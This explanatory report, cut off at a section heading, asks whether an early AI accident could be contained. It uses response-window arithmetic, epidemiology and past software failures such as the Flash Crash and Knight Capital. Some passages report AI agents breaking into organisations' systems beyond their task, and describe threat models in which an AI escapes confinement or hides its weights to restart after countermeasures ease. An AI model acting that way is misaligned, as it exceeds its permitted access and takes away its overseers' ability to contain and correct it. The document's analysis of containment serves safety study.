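# Could an early AI accident be contained, and how fast would it strike?

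## The claim and the terms it uses

An early AI accident is a harmful, unintended failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that happens before AI starts to drive its own progress at a runaway pace. Two questions about such accidents recur in AI safety: could people stop one before the harm became permanent, and how much time would they have? George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and journalist, briefly answered both in io9's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, an essay for a general audience. He wrote that an AI disaster before the "singularity" "will be containable. But just barely." He worried more about how quickly the failing system would do its damage than about how powerful it would be.

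The essay belongs to 2013. Daveski17 (2013), a member of the Wilders Security forum, started a thread under the same title on 1 April of that year, pasted in the opening paragraph and credited io9, so the essay was online by then. Dvorsky's position consists of four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others hold:

1. The first AI disaster will come from a narrow system, "an expert system or super-sophisticated algorithm run amok", and it will come before the singularity.
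2. People will be able to contain it, though only just.
3. The danger lies more in the speed of the damage than in the power of the system.
4. The disaster will probably serve as a call to action ahead of worse ones.

Dvorsky supports these claims very unevenly. He spends much of the essay on speed, with high-frequency share trading as his main example, but hardly argues for containability. His case for it rests on a contrast with the singularity, after which, he thinks, humans lose control for good. He first predicts flatly that the event will be containable, but in the last paragraphs he writes that it will "hopefully" be containable and relatively minor. Some of his examples also count against containment. He imagines a "propagating blight" that would be hard to get rid of, and market crashes with losses that nobody could recover. At least one person in the industry seems to agree with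 him about the call to action. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company who expects no effective government intervention before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster".

### Singularity, intelligence explosion and takeoff

Dvorsky defines the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human general AI that improves itself recursively, meaning that each version helps to build a better one. In the same sentence he offers a looser definition, the development of human-like general AI. The two events could be years apart, and that gap causes some of the problems with his argument.

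The idea is much older than the essay. Muehlhauser (2012) traces it through Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 of an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. The best-known version is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many writers date to 1965. It argues that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

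Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later quotations often drop that condition. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he replied that such a machine would not be a human tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to treat other predicted dates with caution.

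Vinge supplied the word "singularity". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that in 1983 he compared the change to the centre of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that a mathematical singularity is a point where a function's value goes to infinity, such as t = 1 in 1/(1 − t). Many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which stays finite at any given time.

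*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, gives a more usable definition. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. From here on, this report uses "singularity" to mean the same thing. Good's argument does not establish that progress will accelerate, because a machine could design a better machine and still take ten years to do it. Nobody knows whether the acceleration will happen. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with computing power and human labour held fixed, and a self-sustaining acceleration appeared in 49% of the runs. If the singularity never happens, every AI accident is an early one, and Dvorsky's claim applies indefinitely.

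"Takeoff" is the passage from one stated level of AI capability to a much higher one. People disagree about whether it has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still expected the intelligence explosion to come in 2027, according to the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Chan, Hinton and their colleagues likewise describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. By their definition, the AI incidents of 2026 fall before the singularity, so they can be used to test what Dvorsky said.

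### Accident, attack and takeover

Dvorsky describes narrow AI as matching or exceeding human intelligence in one area but not in others. He usually calls it an "expert system", a term that strictly means a program applying rules taken from human specialists. He stretches it to cover Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. General AI can work across many areas. Dvorsky has good grounds for thinking that a system can be dangerous without being general. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that AIs need only "a few specific capabilities" to cause catastrophe.

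Dvorsky is less careful about intention. An accident is harm that nobody meant. In an attack, a person uses an AI system to do harm. In a deliberate takeover, an AI system itself works to gain control over people. Dvorsky's title question seems to be about accidents, yet one of his main examples is an attack by Stuxnet, the American program that infiltrated the software running Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker watches the defence and changes plan, while a faulty trading program usually keeps malfunctioning in the same way.

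Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort the causes more finely. To an existing division of catastrophes into "errors" and "terrors", they add two more causes, which are people who knowingly accept a small chance of a huge disaster for profit or fame, and interactions among many parties, as in an arms race. Real accidents tend to mix causes. In the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, the safety driver was not watching the road and the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. Turchin and Denkenberger still think that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on it.

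AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to distinguish accidents from attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which experienced the break-in as an attack. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI called the actions "unintended", a by-product of the models' attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. If human intention determines whether an event is an accident, this was one, but it was unusual because the system that failed was competently pursuing a goal.

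### Three stages of failure

Turchin and Denkenberger also divide AI disasters by when they happen. A global failure could come before AI starts to improve itself, during its takeoff, or after it has taken over the world.

Before self-improvement, the dangerous systems in Turchin and Denkenberger's classification are narrow programs and robots, and people are mostly to blame. Typical cases include an accident in critical infrastructure and a wrong command to a robotic army. During takeoff, the danger comes from what they call "young AI", which is slightly above human level and already improving itself. It is short of time because its owners may switch it off and rival systems may overtake it, and it might stage a catastrophe to escape its confinement. After a takeover, the AI is strong enough to carry out its final goals, which may be wrong. It might also break down while everything depends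 on it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect failures to be most likely and most serious between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of AIs reaches global power.

Dvorsky's accident clearly belongs before self-improvement, but it could be much smaller than what Turchin and Denkenberger call a "catastrophe", which means human extinction or the end of civilisation. They explicitly exclude self-driving car accidents. A regional blackout that killed thousands would count as a disaster for Dvorsky but would not meet their definition of a catastrophe.

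Their analysis also counts against treating "before the singularity" as meaning "containable". They consider a computer virus equipped with narrow AI, which could write convincing phishing emails and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. They think it would not cause extinction if it hit only one domain, such as home electrical systems. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, or people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. But they think a sudden breakthrough or a synchronised attack could cause a global catastrophe, especially if somebody built the virus to do maximum damage. So even without self-improving AI, containment depends on how widely the harm can spread and how much warning people get. However, the gravest case they describe is an attack, so Dvorsky could still be right about accidents.

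### How fast an accident strikes and how fast AI improves

In discussions of AI risk, "fast" can refer to onset speed or takeoff speed. Onset speed is how fast an accident does harm once it has begun, and it ranges from seconds to weeks. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows, and the usual estimates range from months to decades. Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish a hard takeoff, in which one AI gains world domination in weeks or months, from a soft takeoff, in which many AIs develop over years. In the most extreme scenarios, takeoff lasts only days or weeks, which overlaps with the range for onset speed and may be one reason why people confuse the two.

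An accident's speed often doesn't match the pace of AI progress. The Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in some five minutes, was very fast, but AI was then improving slowly by today's standards. According to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a misconfigured test environment gave Anthropic's Claude models access to the internet, and between April and July 2026 they got into the systems of three real organisations. Each intrusion may have been quick, but the whole failure lasted months, while AI was advancing rapidly. Other failures are slow by nature, such as the gradual loss of control described in the *Hindustan Times* article, in which a system's performance drifts unnoticed while human monitoring weakens.

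Confusing the speed of takeoff with the speed of an accident produces bad arguments on both sides. Convincing evidence that takeoff will last twenty years would be good news for people drafting safety law, but it wouldn't help a power grid operator judge whether a faulty controller could black out a region in four seconds. The 2010 Flash Crash is also not a sign that AI will leap past humans overnight. The trading programs were fast because computers can place orders in milliseconds, and they were not redesigning themselves.

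The remedies differ as well. A fast onset requires alarms and cut-offs that work without waiting for people to deliberate, while a fast takeoff requires more time or an agreement to slow down. Dvorsky makes the two easy to confuse by using similar language for both. He describes the singularity hitting "like a bomb" and, a few pages later, narrow AI making sweeping changes "in the blink of an eye".

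The two speeds do influence each other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that developers can put improved AI systems straight back to work on AI research, without the years it takes to produce new hardware. In a fast takeoff, a system that causes an accident may therefore have a stronger successor by the time investigators understand what went wrong. This leaves less time to learn between accidents, though it doesn't necessarily make any single accident faster.

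### What the essay expected and what came

Dvorsky thought the first true AI catastrophe was several decades off. He wrote that infrastructure in 2013 was not integrated enough for something really terrible to happen, but that it would be by the 2040s, "if not sooner". An early commenter in Daveski17's thread replied that it could happen without waiting decades, because the world already depended on an internet full of security holes.

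Smaller failures came sooner. The company Manifold Security has counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The 2026 cases listed by Tribune Online involve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and include break-ins at companies, access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal and a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. None of these is a blackout or a nuclear accident, so Dvorsky's date for a catastrophe remains untested.

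Dvorsky's description of the AI that would cause the accident has held up less well. He feared a powerful but stupid machine. Watson had answered Toronto when asked for a city in the category "U.S. Cities", and he reasoned that a system with so little common sense could do terrible things if people gave it enough responsibility. The agents of 2026 ran on general-purpose models, and those at Hugging Face caused trouble because they were good at finding a way to their goal. Dvorsky came close to this when he described a powerful system that follows a badly worded goal and gives one part of it far too much weight, but he attributed that failure to narrow AI in the last years before the singularity.

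His scheme has no place for a system that is general but not improving itself at a runaway pace. Turchin and Denkenberger do consider human-level AI that does not improve itself, and they expect many of its risks to resemble those of narrow AI. If so, Dvorsky's claims about speed and containment could apply to today's agents with little change. But Turchin and Denkenberger also observe that narrow AI depends mainly on humans, whereas a general agent that meets an obstacle can look for a way around it, and that obstacle may be the measure meant to contain it.

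## What it means to contain an accident that still does severe harm

Dvorsky never defines "containable". In the io9 essay he writes that unintended consequences are one thing and "containability is quite another", then moves on to share trading. He can't mean harmless, because he warns that "something terrible may have happened" before anyone understands what is going on. His claim needs a definition under which it could be false, and people who respond to computer break-ins and epidemics have already worked out most of one.

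### Four tests of containment

To count as contained, an accident should pass four tests:

1. The harmful process has stopped growing.
2. People know everything it has affected.
3. People have removed its cause.
4. Society can still recover from the harm.

The tests of growth, extent and cause come from cybersecurity. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) use "containment" narrowly, to mean preventing an incident from expanding. They treat eradication, such as deleting malware and fixing the vulnerabilities it exploited, as a separate step. They also describe estimating an incident's magnitude as one of the hardest parts of incident response. Responders who estimate it carelessly can leave the incident running on machines they didn't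 check, so the extent of the damage needs its own test.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the severity of a catastrophe from humanity's ability to recover from it, which is useful for the recovery test. The test applies to society as a whole, since people who die cannot recover. It is also hard to apply early because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some chosen date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain what made recovery impossible.

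Gruetzemacher's standard in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is less strict. He allows a contained AI system to survive as long as it can't operate freely, and leaves its removal to a later step he calls threat neutralization. But he warns that lifting the containment measures before that step means starting over, so an accident that passes only the growth test stays contained only as long as the emergency measures last.

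Containment differs from prevention, which acts before any harm begins, for example by giving an agent read-only access to a database so that it can't delete the data. It also differs from shutdown, which is one means of containment and doesn't always work. Sienicki and Sienicki note that switching off a component may not stop the process it belongs to, because other programs and people may already be acting on its output. Recovery comes after containment and can be slow. According to Nelson and colleagues, organisations once responded to and recovered from most incidents within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. An accident can therefore pass the recovery test long before anyone has finished repairing the damage.

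### The response window

The simplest kind of accident does damage at a constant rate, and the harm equals that rate multiplied by the time people take to stop it. A faulty program that loses $1 million a minute loses $10 million if its operators take ten minutes to stop it. Gizmodo reports that Paul Scharre, who used to work on autonomous-weapons policy at the US Department of Defense, applied much the same reasoning to weapons. A person who monitors a semi-autonomous weapon can hit the kill switch when it begins to fail. Scharre worried about the damage a fully autonomous weapon could do before a human could intervene.

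The response window runs from the first harmful action until the process stops growing. In that time, somebody has to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. Sienicki and Sienicki add understanding the problem as a step between detection and decision, but they note that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation and that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign alone. Improvising lengthens the window. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising everything would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and it wants states to have ready-made tools for particular situations.

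The arithmetic gets much worse when the harm grows, as it does when a program copies itself from machine to machine. (The Morris worm spread that way in 1988.) If the harm doubles every d hours and the response window lasts W hours, then

final harm = initial harm × 2^(W/d)

If harm doubles every hour, it grows 1,024-fold over a ten-hour window and 32-fold over a five-hour window. Halving the window therefore cuts the final harm to one thirty-second, whereas it would only cut it in half if the accident did the same amount of damage every hour. An hour saved at any stage has the same effect. Suppose detection takes six hours, the decision three and stopping the process one. Deciding in one hour instead of three removes two doublings and leaves a quarter of the harm, as does detecting the problem in four hours instead of six. Any such process eventually runs out of vulnerable machines or of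 money to lose, and from then on the formula overstates the harm.

The process keeps spreading while people respond to it, and it shrinks only if they remove it faster than it grows. If it doubles every hour and responders then remove 60% of it, it ends each hour at 80% of its previous size and will die out. If they remove only 40%, it still grows by 20% an hour. In epidemiology, the same condition is that the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, must fall below one. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* distinguishes the reproduction number without diagnosis, with diagnosis alone, and with both diagnosis and contact tracing. Comparing the three shows how much diagnosis and contact tracing each reduce the spread.

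Hidden spread can defeat a fast response. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* describes work by Fraser and colleagues on why the SARS epidemic of 2002–3 could be controlled despite its rapid early spread. They identified three important quantities: the reproduction number, the time between one infection and the next, and the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear. According to *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, isolating only people with symptoms cannot control an outbreak if the reproduction number and the share of infections from people with few symptoms are both high. One modelling study reviewed in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* also found that the delay between symptoms and isolation affects whether control succeeds.

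People may notice a software failure on some machines and miss it on others. In the example with hourly doubling, responders who can see less than half of the process will fail to contain it, even if they instantly remove everything they see. They can instead act on everything at once, such as by disconnecting a whole network. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes the same choice in public health, where measures aimed at the whole population will most likely contain an epidemic, but at high cost.

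The size of the response team matters too, because people can usually remove only a fixed number of cases per hour, however many there are. If a team can clean 100 machines an hour and the number of infected machines doubles every hour, the team can contain the infection only if it starts before about 144 machines are infected. Beyond that point, new infections outnumber the machines it cleans. An infection that starts on one machine gets there in a little over seven hours. After that, the team needs more people or a cruder measure.

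### Between severe and irreversible harm

An accident can do severe harm and still be contained if society can recover from it. This implies two thresholds: a lower one above which harm is severe, and an upper one above which society can't recover. A severe accident is contained if its harm stays below the upper threshold, and "just barely" contained if it ends close to that threshold.

A workable measure for the lower threshold is the definition of a "catastrophe" in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which is death, injury or loss of property on the scale of a major natural disaster. The definition includes events that kill only dozens of people, so it roughly matches this report's threshold for severe harm. The upper threshold corresponds to the outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki call existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover,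 and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Gruetzemacher uses a related pair of terms from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, where regaining control of an AI system is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". These terms describe control rather than harm, though, and an AI system could permanently escape control without doing much damage.

Epidemiologists already use the word this way. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* simulates outbreaks that start with 20 cases and counts each one as "controlled" if it dies out before reaching 10,000. An outbreak that ended at 9,000 cases would count as controlled, even though it would be a disaster for the people who caught the disease.

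Suppose an accident initially causes 1 unit of harm, and the harm doubles every hour. The harm becomes severe at 100 units and irreversible at 10,000.

| Response window | Final harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 32 | Contained, below severe |
| 10 hours | 1,024 | Contained but severe |
| 13 hours | 8,192 | Contained, just barely |
| 14 hours | 16,384 | Irreversible |

The harm becomes severe after about 6.6 hours and irreversible after about 13.3, so a response that takes twice as long as the onset of severe harm is too late. If damage accumulated at a constant rate, a response would have to take a hundred times as long as the onset to be too late. Dvorsky's "just barely" fits a growing accident much better than a steady one.

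Dvorsky's phrase is an oddly exact forecast, even for a growing accident. The harm is within a factor of two of the upper threshold only during the last doubling, which here means the last hour. Unless something makes response times cluster in that hour, most accidents will end either well below the threshold or beyond it, and Dvorsky gives no reason to expect such clustering. His phrase makes more sense as a claim that people would have so little time to spare that nobody could promise beforehand that the accident would be containable. The highest of five warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is close to that reading, since it includes harm at scale "with limited containment options" and corrective measures that don't work.

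Thin margins matter more if accidents keep happening. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If each severe accident independently had a 2% chance of crossing the upper threshold, the chance of at least one crossing in fifty accidents would be about 64%. So Dvorsky could be right about the first AI disaster, but that wouldn't be reassuring about later ones.

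### Cases that strain the definition

An accident can be over before anybody notices it. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital group's patient records in forty seconds and then goes idle. The staff find out the next morning, work out what it deleted, revoke its access and restore the records from backups. All four tests come out well, even though nobody stopped the process. The agent stopped because it ran out of records it had permission to delete, so the harm was limited by whoever set those permissions. An accident like this would support Dvorsky's forecast that early disasters stay limited, but it wouldn't be evidence of whether people can contain one that keeps growing. If a process could do irreversible harm in forty seconds, people would respond too late, and only limits already in place could help.

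A harder case is a process that people have stopped everywhere except in one dormant copy. It passes the growth test but fails on cause, and it also fails on extent if nobody knows about the copy. In the model, the harm returns to its initial value and can start doubling again from there. Gruetzemacher describes a hostile version, in which an AI system hides its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) across consumer devices, along with a program that watches the news for signs that people are relaxing their countermeasures. The system would restart with knowledge from its failed attempt. A forgotten copy of a faulty program is less dangerous, because the program wouldn't plan ahead and its operators would be better prepared the second time. In both versions, people have suspended the accident, and they contain it only when they find the last copy or make it unable to run.

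The definition is also harder to apply when people can switch a system off only by stopping a service they need. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find intervention difficult, because it has no workable alternative to the system. That lengthens the decision part of the response window. The total must also include the harm done by the shutdown itself. Suppose the shutdown does 500 units of harm and the harm from the accident again doubles every hour. If operators wait until the accident has done as much harm as the shutdown would, they will act after about nine hours, and the total will be about 1,012 units. If they act after five hours, it will be 532. Operators should therefore weigh the harm from a shutdown against the harm the accident has yet to do, rather than the harm it has done so far.

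In the extreme case, an emergency shutdown could itself do enough harm to cross the upper threshold. Gruetzemacher thinks that shutting down critical infrastructure could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and he would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control altogether. He wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that people can survive it. In the model, making a shutdown less harmful reduces the total harm both directly and by shortening the time taken to decide.

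### Whether speed alone takes control away

Dvorsky's worry about speed has a more careful version. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki entry of 2024, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out an argument in four steps:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society.
2. Faster changes reduce human control, because people need time to notice problems while they are small and to make choices that are better than random.
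3. Events could move so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If humans aren't involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

Grace, Young and Hart compare the problem to stopping a car, where the stopping distance includes how far the car travels while the driver reacts. Perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to use them. Likewise, even if an off switch works instantly, it takes time to detect the accident and decide to use the switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, makes the point more strongly. Scientific American quotes his view that an AI "runs on a different timescale than you do", so by the time a person thinks of doing something, it is too late.

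The AI Impacts entry covers several kinds of speed. AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace, which bears directly on accidents. The entry also considers how quickly developers produce new AI systems, how quickly AI produces other technologies such as weapons, and how quickly society changes as a result. Speed in these three areas would mainly leave people less time to prepare between accidents.

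Grace, Young and Hart also object that it is unclear whether AI will accelerate progress much more than other technologies do, or whether deliberate steering has much to do with a civilisation's survival. The argument also seems to support worrying about many technologies, and it is unclear whether it picks out the ones that deserve worry. For accidents, the most important objection is that AI would speed up detection and response as well as the harm. The entry has no measurements of either effect, so it leaves open which would be larger.

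In the response-window model, for given thresholds and a given starting harm, final harm depends on W/d, the response window divided by the doubling time. If harm doubles every hour and the response takes ten hours, the initial harm grows 1,024-fold. It grows by the same factor if it doubles every six minutes and the response takes one hour. Likewise, when damage accrues at a constant rate, ten times the rate over a tenth of the window causes the same loss. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts traditional industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread through connected networks in minutes. That difference is alarming only if responders keep working at the pace of industrial accidents.

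Part of the response may well speed up too. In the earlier ten-hour example, detection took six hours, the decision three and stopping the process one. If AI makes the accident, the detection and the stopping ten times faster, but a committee still needs three hours to decide, the window shrinks to 3.7 hours but holds 37 doublings instead of ten. Thirty-seven doublings are a more than hundred-billion-fold increase, so in practice the process would reach everything it could reach. The objection that defences will also get faster therefore works only if the decision speeds up as well.

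People can prepare for an accident that moves too fast for them by deciding in advance what will trigger a response. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically cut the connections through which an accident spreads and can be quickly reset. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency goes wrong, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety limit is exceeded. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software quarantine malware or isolate a compromised machine automatically. With such devices, people who can't react in time may still have some control, because somebody chose the limit beforehand. Circuit breakers work less well against kinds of accident that nobody foresaw. Gruetzemacher also thinks they are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, where a false alarm would do too much damage.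 People would therefore still have to decide on the most drastic measures in the short time available.

The ratio also changes once an accident has begun. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a feedback loop in which a communications failure hinders emergency coordination, and the resulting delay in repairs makes the failure worse. Defences that look independent can also fail together if they rely on the same networks. In both situations the response takes longer as the harm grows, so a response that looked fast enough in a drill may be too slow.

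How the balance changes over the years is a separate matter. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it with a "capability–control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences at time t. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrain and interrupt those systems. Sienicki and Sienicki say that nobody has a common scale for the two, so the subtraction is shorthand. Even with a scale, a widening gap wouldn't prove that control had become inadequate, because the safeguards might have spare capacity. A constant gap might also have been unsafe all along.

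They also compare the interval between important changes to deployed AI systems with the time people need to assess each change and respond adequately. When changes come faster than responses, control lags behind. This lag is not necessarily dangerous, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may postpone deployment. The two times can be compared directly because they are in the same units, unlike capability and control. The response window and the doubling time also share units, and investigators can estimate their ratio from records of past accidents.

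## Fast accidents in markets and software from 1988 to 2024

Six well-known fast software accidents give some idea of how long people take to notice a runaway process and stop it. None involved AI in today's sense. The programs followed fixed rules, so they resemble Dvorsky's runaway algorithm more than a system that makes plans.

The six incidents differ in intention. Knight Capital's trading loss and CrowdStrike's faulty update were mistakes. According to the io9 essay, Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, wrote his worm to measure the size of the internet. The Flash Crash was mostly an accident, but Encyclopedia.pub reports that US prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. The charges included "spoofing" (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them) just before the crash. Nobody knows who released the Slammer worm or why. NotPetya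 was an attack that spread beyond its apparent target.

| Case | Onset | Time to detection | Time to stop | Harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Thousands of computers within hours | Hours | About 2 days at most sites | Up to 6,000 computers infected | University experts removed it |
| Slammer worm, January 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Under an hour | About 10 minutes | At least 75,000 computers infected; flights and cash machines disrupted | It ran out of vulnerable computers |
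| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Prices fell 5–6% within minutes | Half a second for the last plunge, by an automatic rule | About 5 minutes in the futures market | About $1 trillion of market value, most of it briefly | A five-second trading pause |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Immediate, at the market's opening | Almost immediate | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Knight stopped sending orders |
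| NotPetya (attack), June 2017 | Hours | Hours | Varied by company | Billions of dollars | Companies disconnected and rebuilt their networks |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Immediate, as computers received it | Under 78 minutes | 78 minutes | 8.5 million Windows devices affected | CrowdStrike withdrew the update |

NotPetya's timing is the least certain. The malware entered Ukrainian companies on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many of them used. It then spread through the internal networks of multinational firms, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars. Each company fought the malware on its own network, so there was no single moment when it stopped. The case is better evidence of how far damage can spread than of how fast, because the attackers apparently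 targeted one country but the malware harmed companies on several continents.

### The five-second halt in the Flash Crash

The Flash Crash happened on 6 May 2010, not 5 May as Dvorsky writes. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and the SEC), prices were already down that day when they fell a further 5–6% within minutes. Dvorsky's figure of about 9% in five minutes therefore probably includes losses from earlier in the day.

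The most precise timings come from the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Duffy (2010) described the sequence to a US Senate committee on behalf of CME Group, which runs the exchange. At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. The gap between buyers' and sellers' best prices then widened sharply for less than a millisecond. This triggered the exchange's "stop logic", a rule that automatically pauses trading when too few buyers or sellers remain near the current price. Trading resumed after five seconds at 1,056.75, and in the next three minutes the price rose more than 40 points, or nearly 4%.

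No human supervisor could have made that decision in time, and the pause did not require anyone to find out what had gone wrong. According to the investigators' account in the io9 essay, trading programs had made the fall worse by selling aggressively and then withdrawing from the market. The five-second pause gave buyers a chance to return before the programs could drive the price down further.

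The price might have recovered without the pause, and CME Group had an interest in crediting its own device. The half-second also makes the response look faster than it was, because it counts only from the last plunge. The pause came more than five minutes after 2:40, when the exchanges later judged that prices had begun to go wrong.

The pause covered only one market, and trading in individual shares went badly wrong elsewhere. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. The SEC counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. A sale at half the earlier price did not meet the 60% threshold, so the seller still bore the loss.

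CME Group (2010) responded to the regulators' findings by urging them to require similar pauses in all markets, particularly the fragmented market in shares. New rules followed, but Encyclopedia.pub describes them as inadequate in another flash crash on 24 August 2015. That day, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share, diverged from the value of what the funds held. So automatic halts can work faster than any person, but a halt in one market doesn't protect the others.

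### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had no automatic halt where it needed one. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how a small mistake led to a huge loss. Knight's system split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

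In July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old trading function called Power Peg, and the switch still activated it on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

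From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails about the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw an unusual volume of positions building up, but the monitoring tool lagged, showed no limits and raised no alarms. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

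The technology staff spent most of the response window trying to find the fault while the system went on trading, although they could have disconnected it without understanding the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

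In the constant-rate version of the response-window model, Knight's loss works out at:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

The real rate of loss was probably not constant, because the failed repair spread the fault to more servers. Suppose the repair came after 20 minutes and multiplied the rate by eight, since eight servers were now faulty instead of one. For losses to total $460 million, the initial rate would have been about $2.1 million a minute, and a five-minute stop would have cost only about $10 million. The order doesn't support an exact figure, but if the losses did accelerate, an early stop would have saved more than the simple calculation suggests.

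An automatic limit could have acted in much less than five minutes. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $148 million a minute. At that pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

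The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required such controls. SEC (2013) describes the Knight case, which ended in a $12 million payment, as the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

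Society absorbed Knight's loss easily, but the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that it pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy. In July 2013, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm.

### When the harm doubles in seconds

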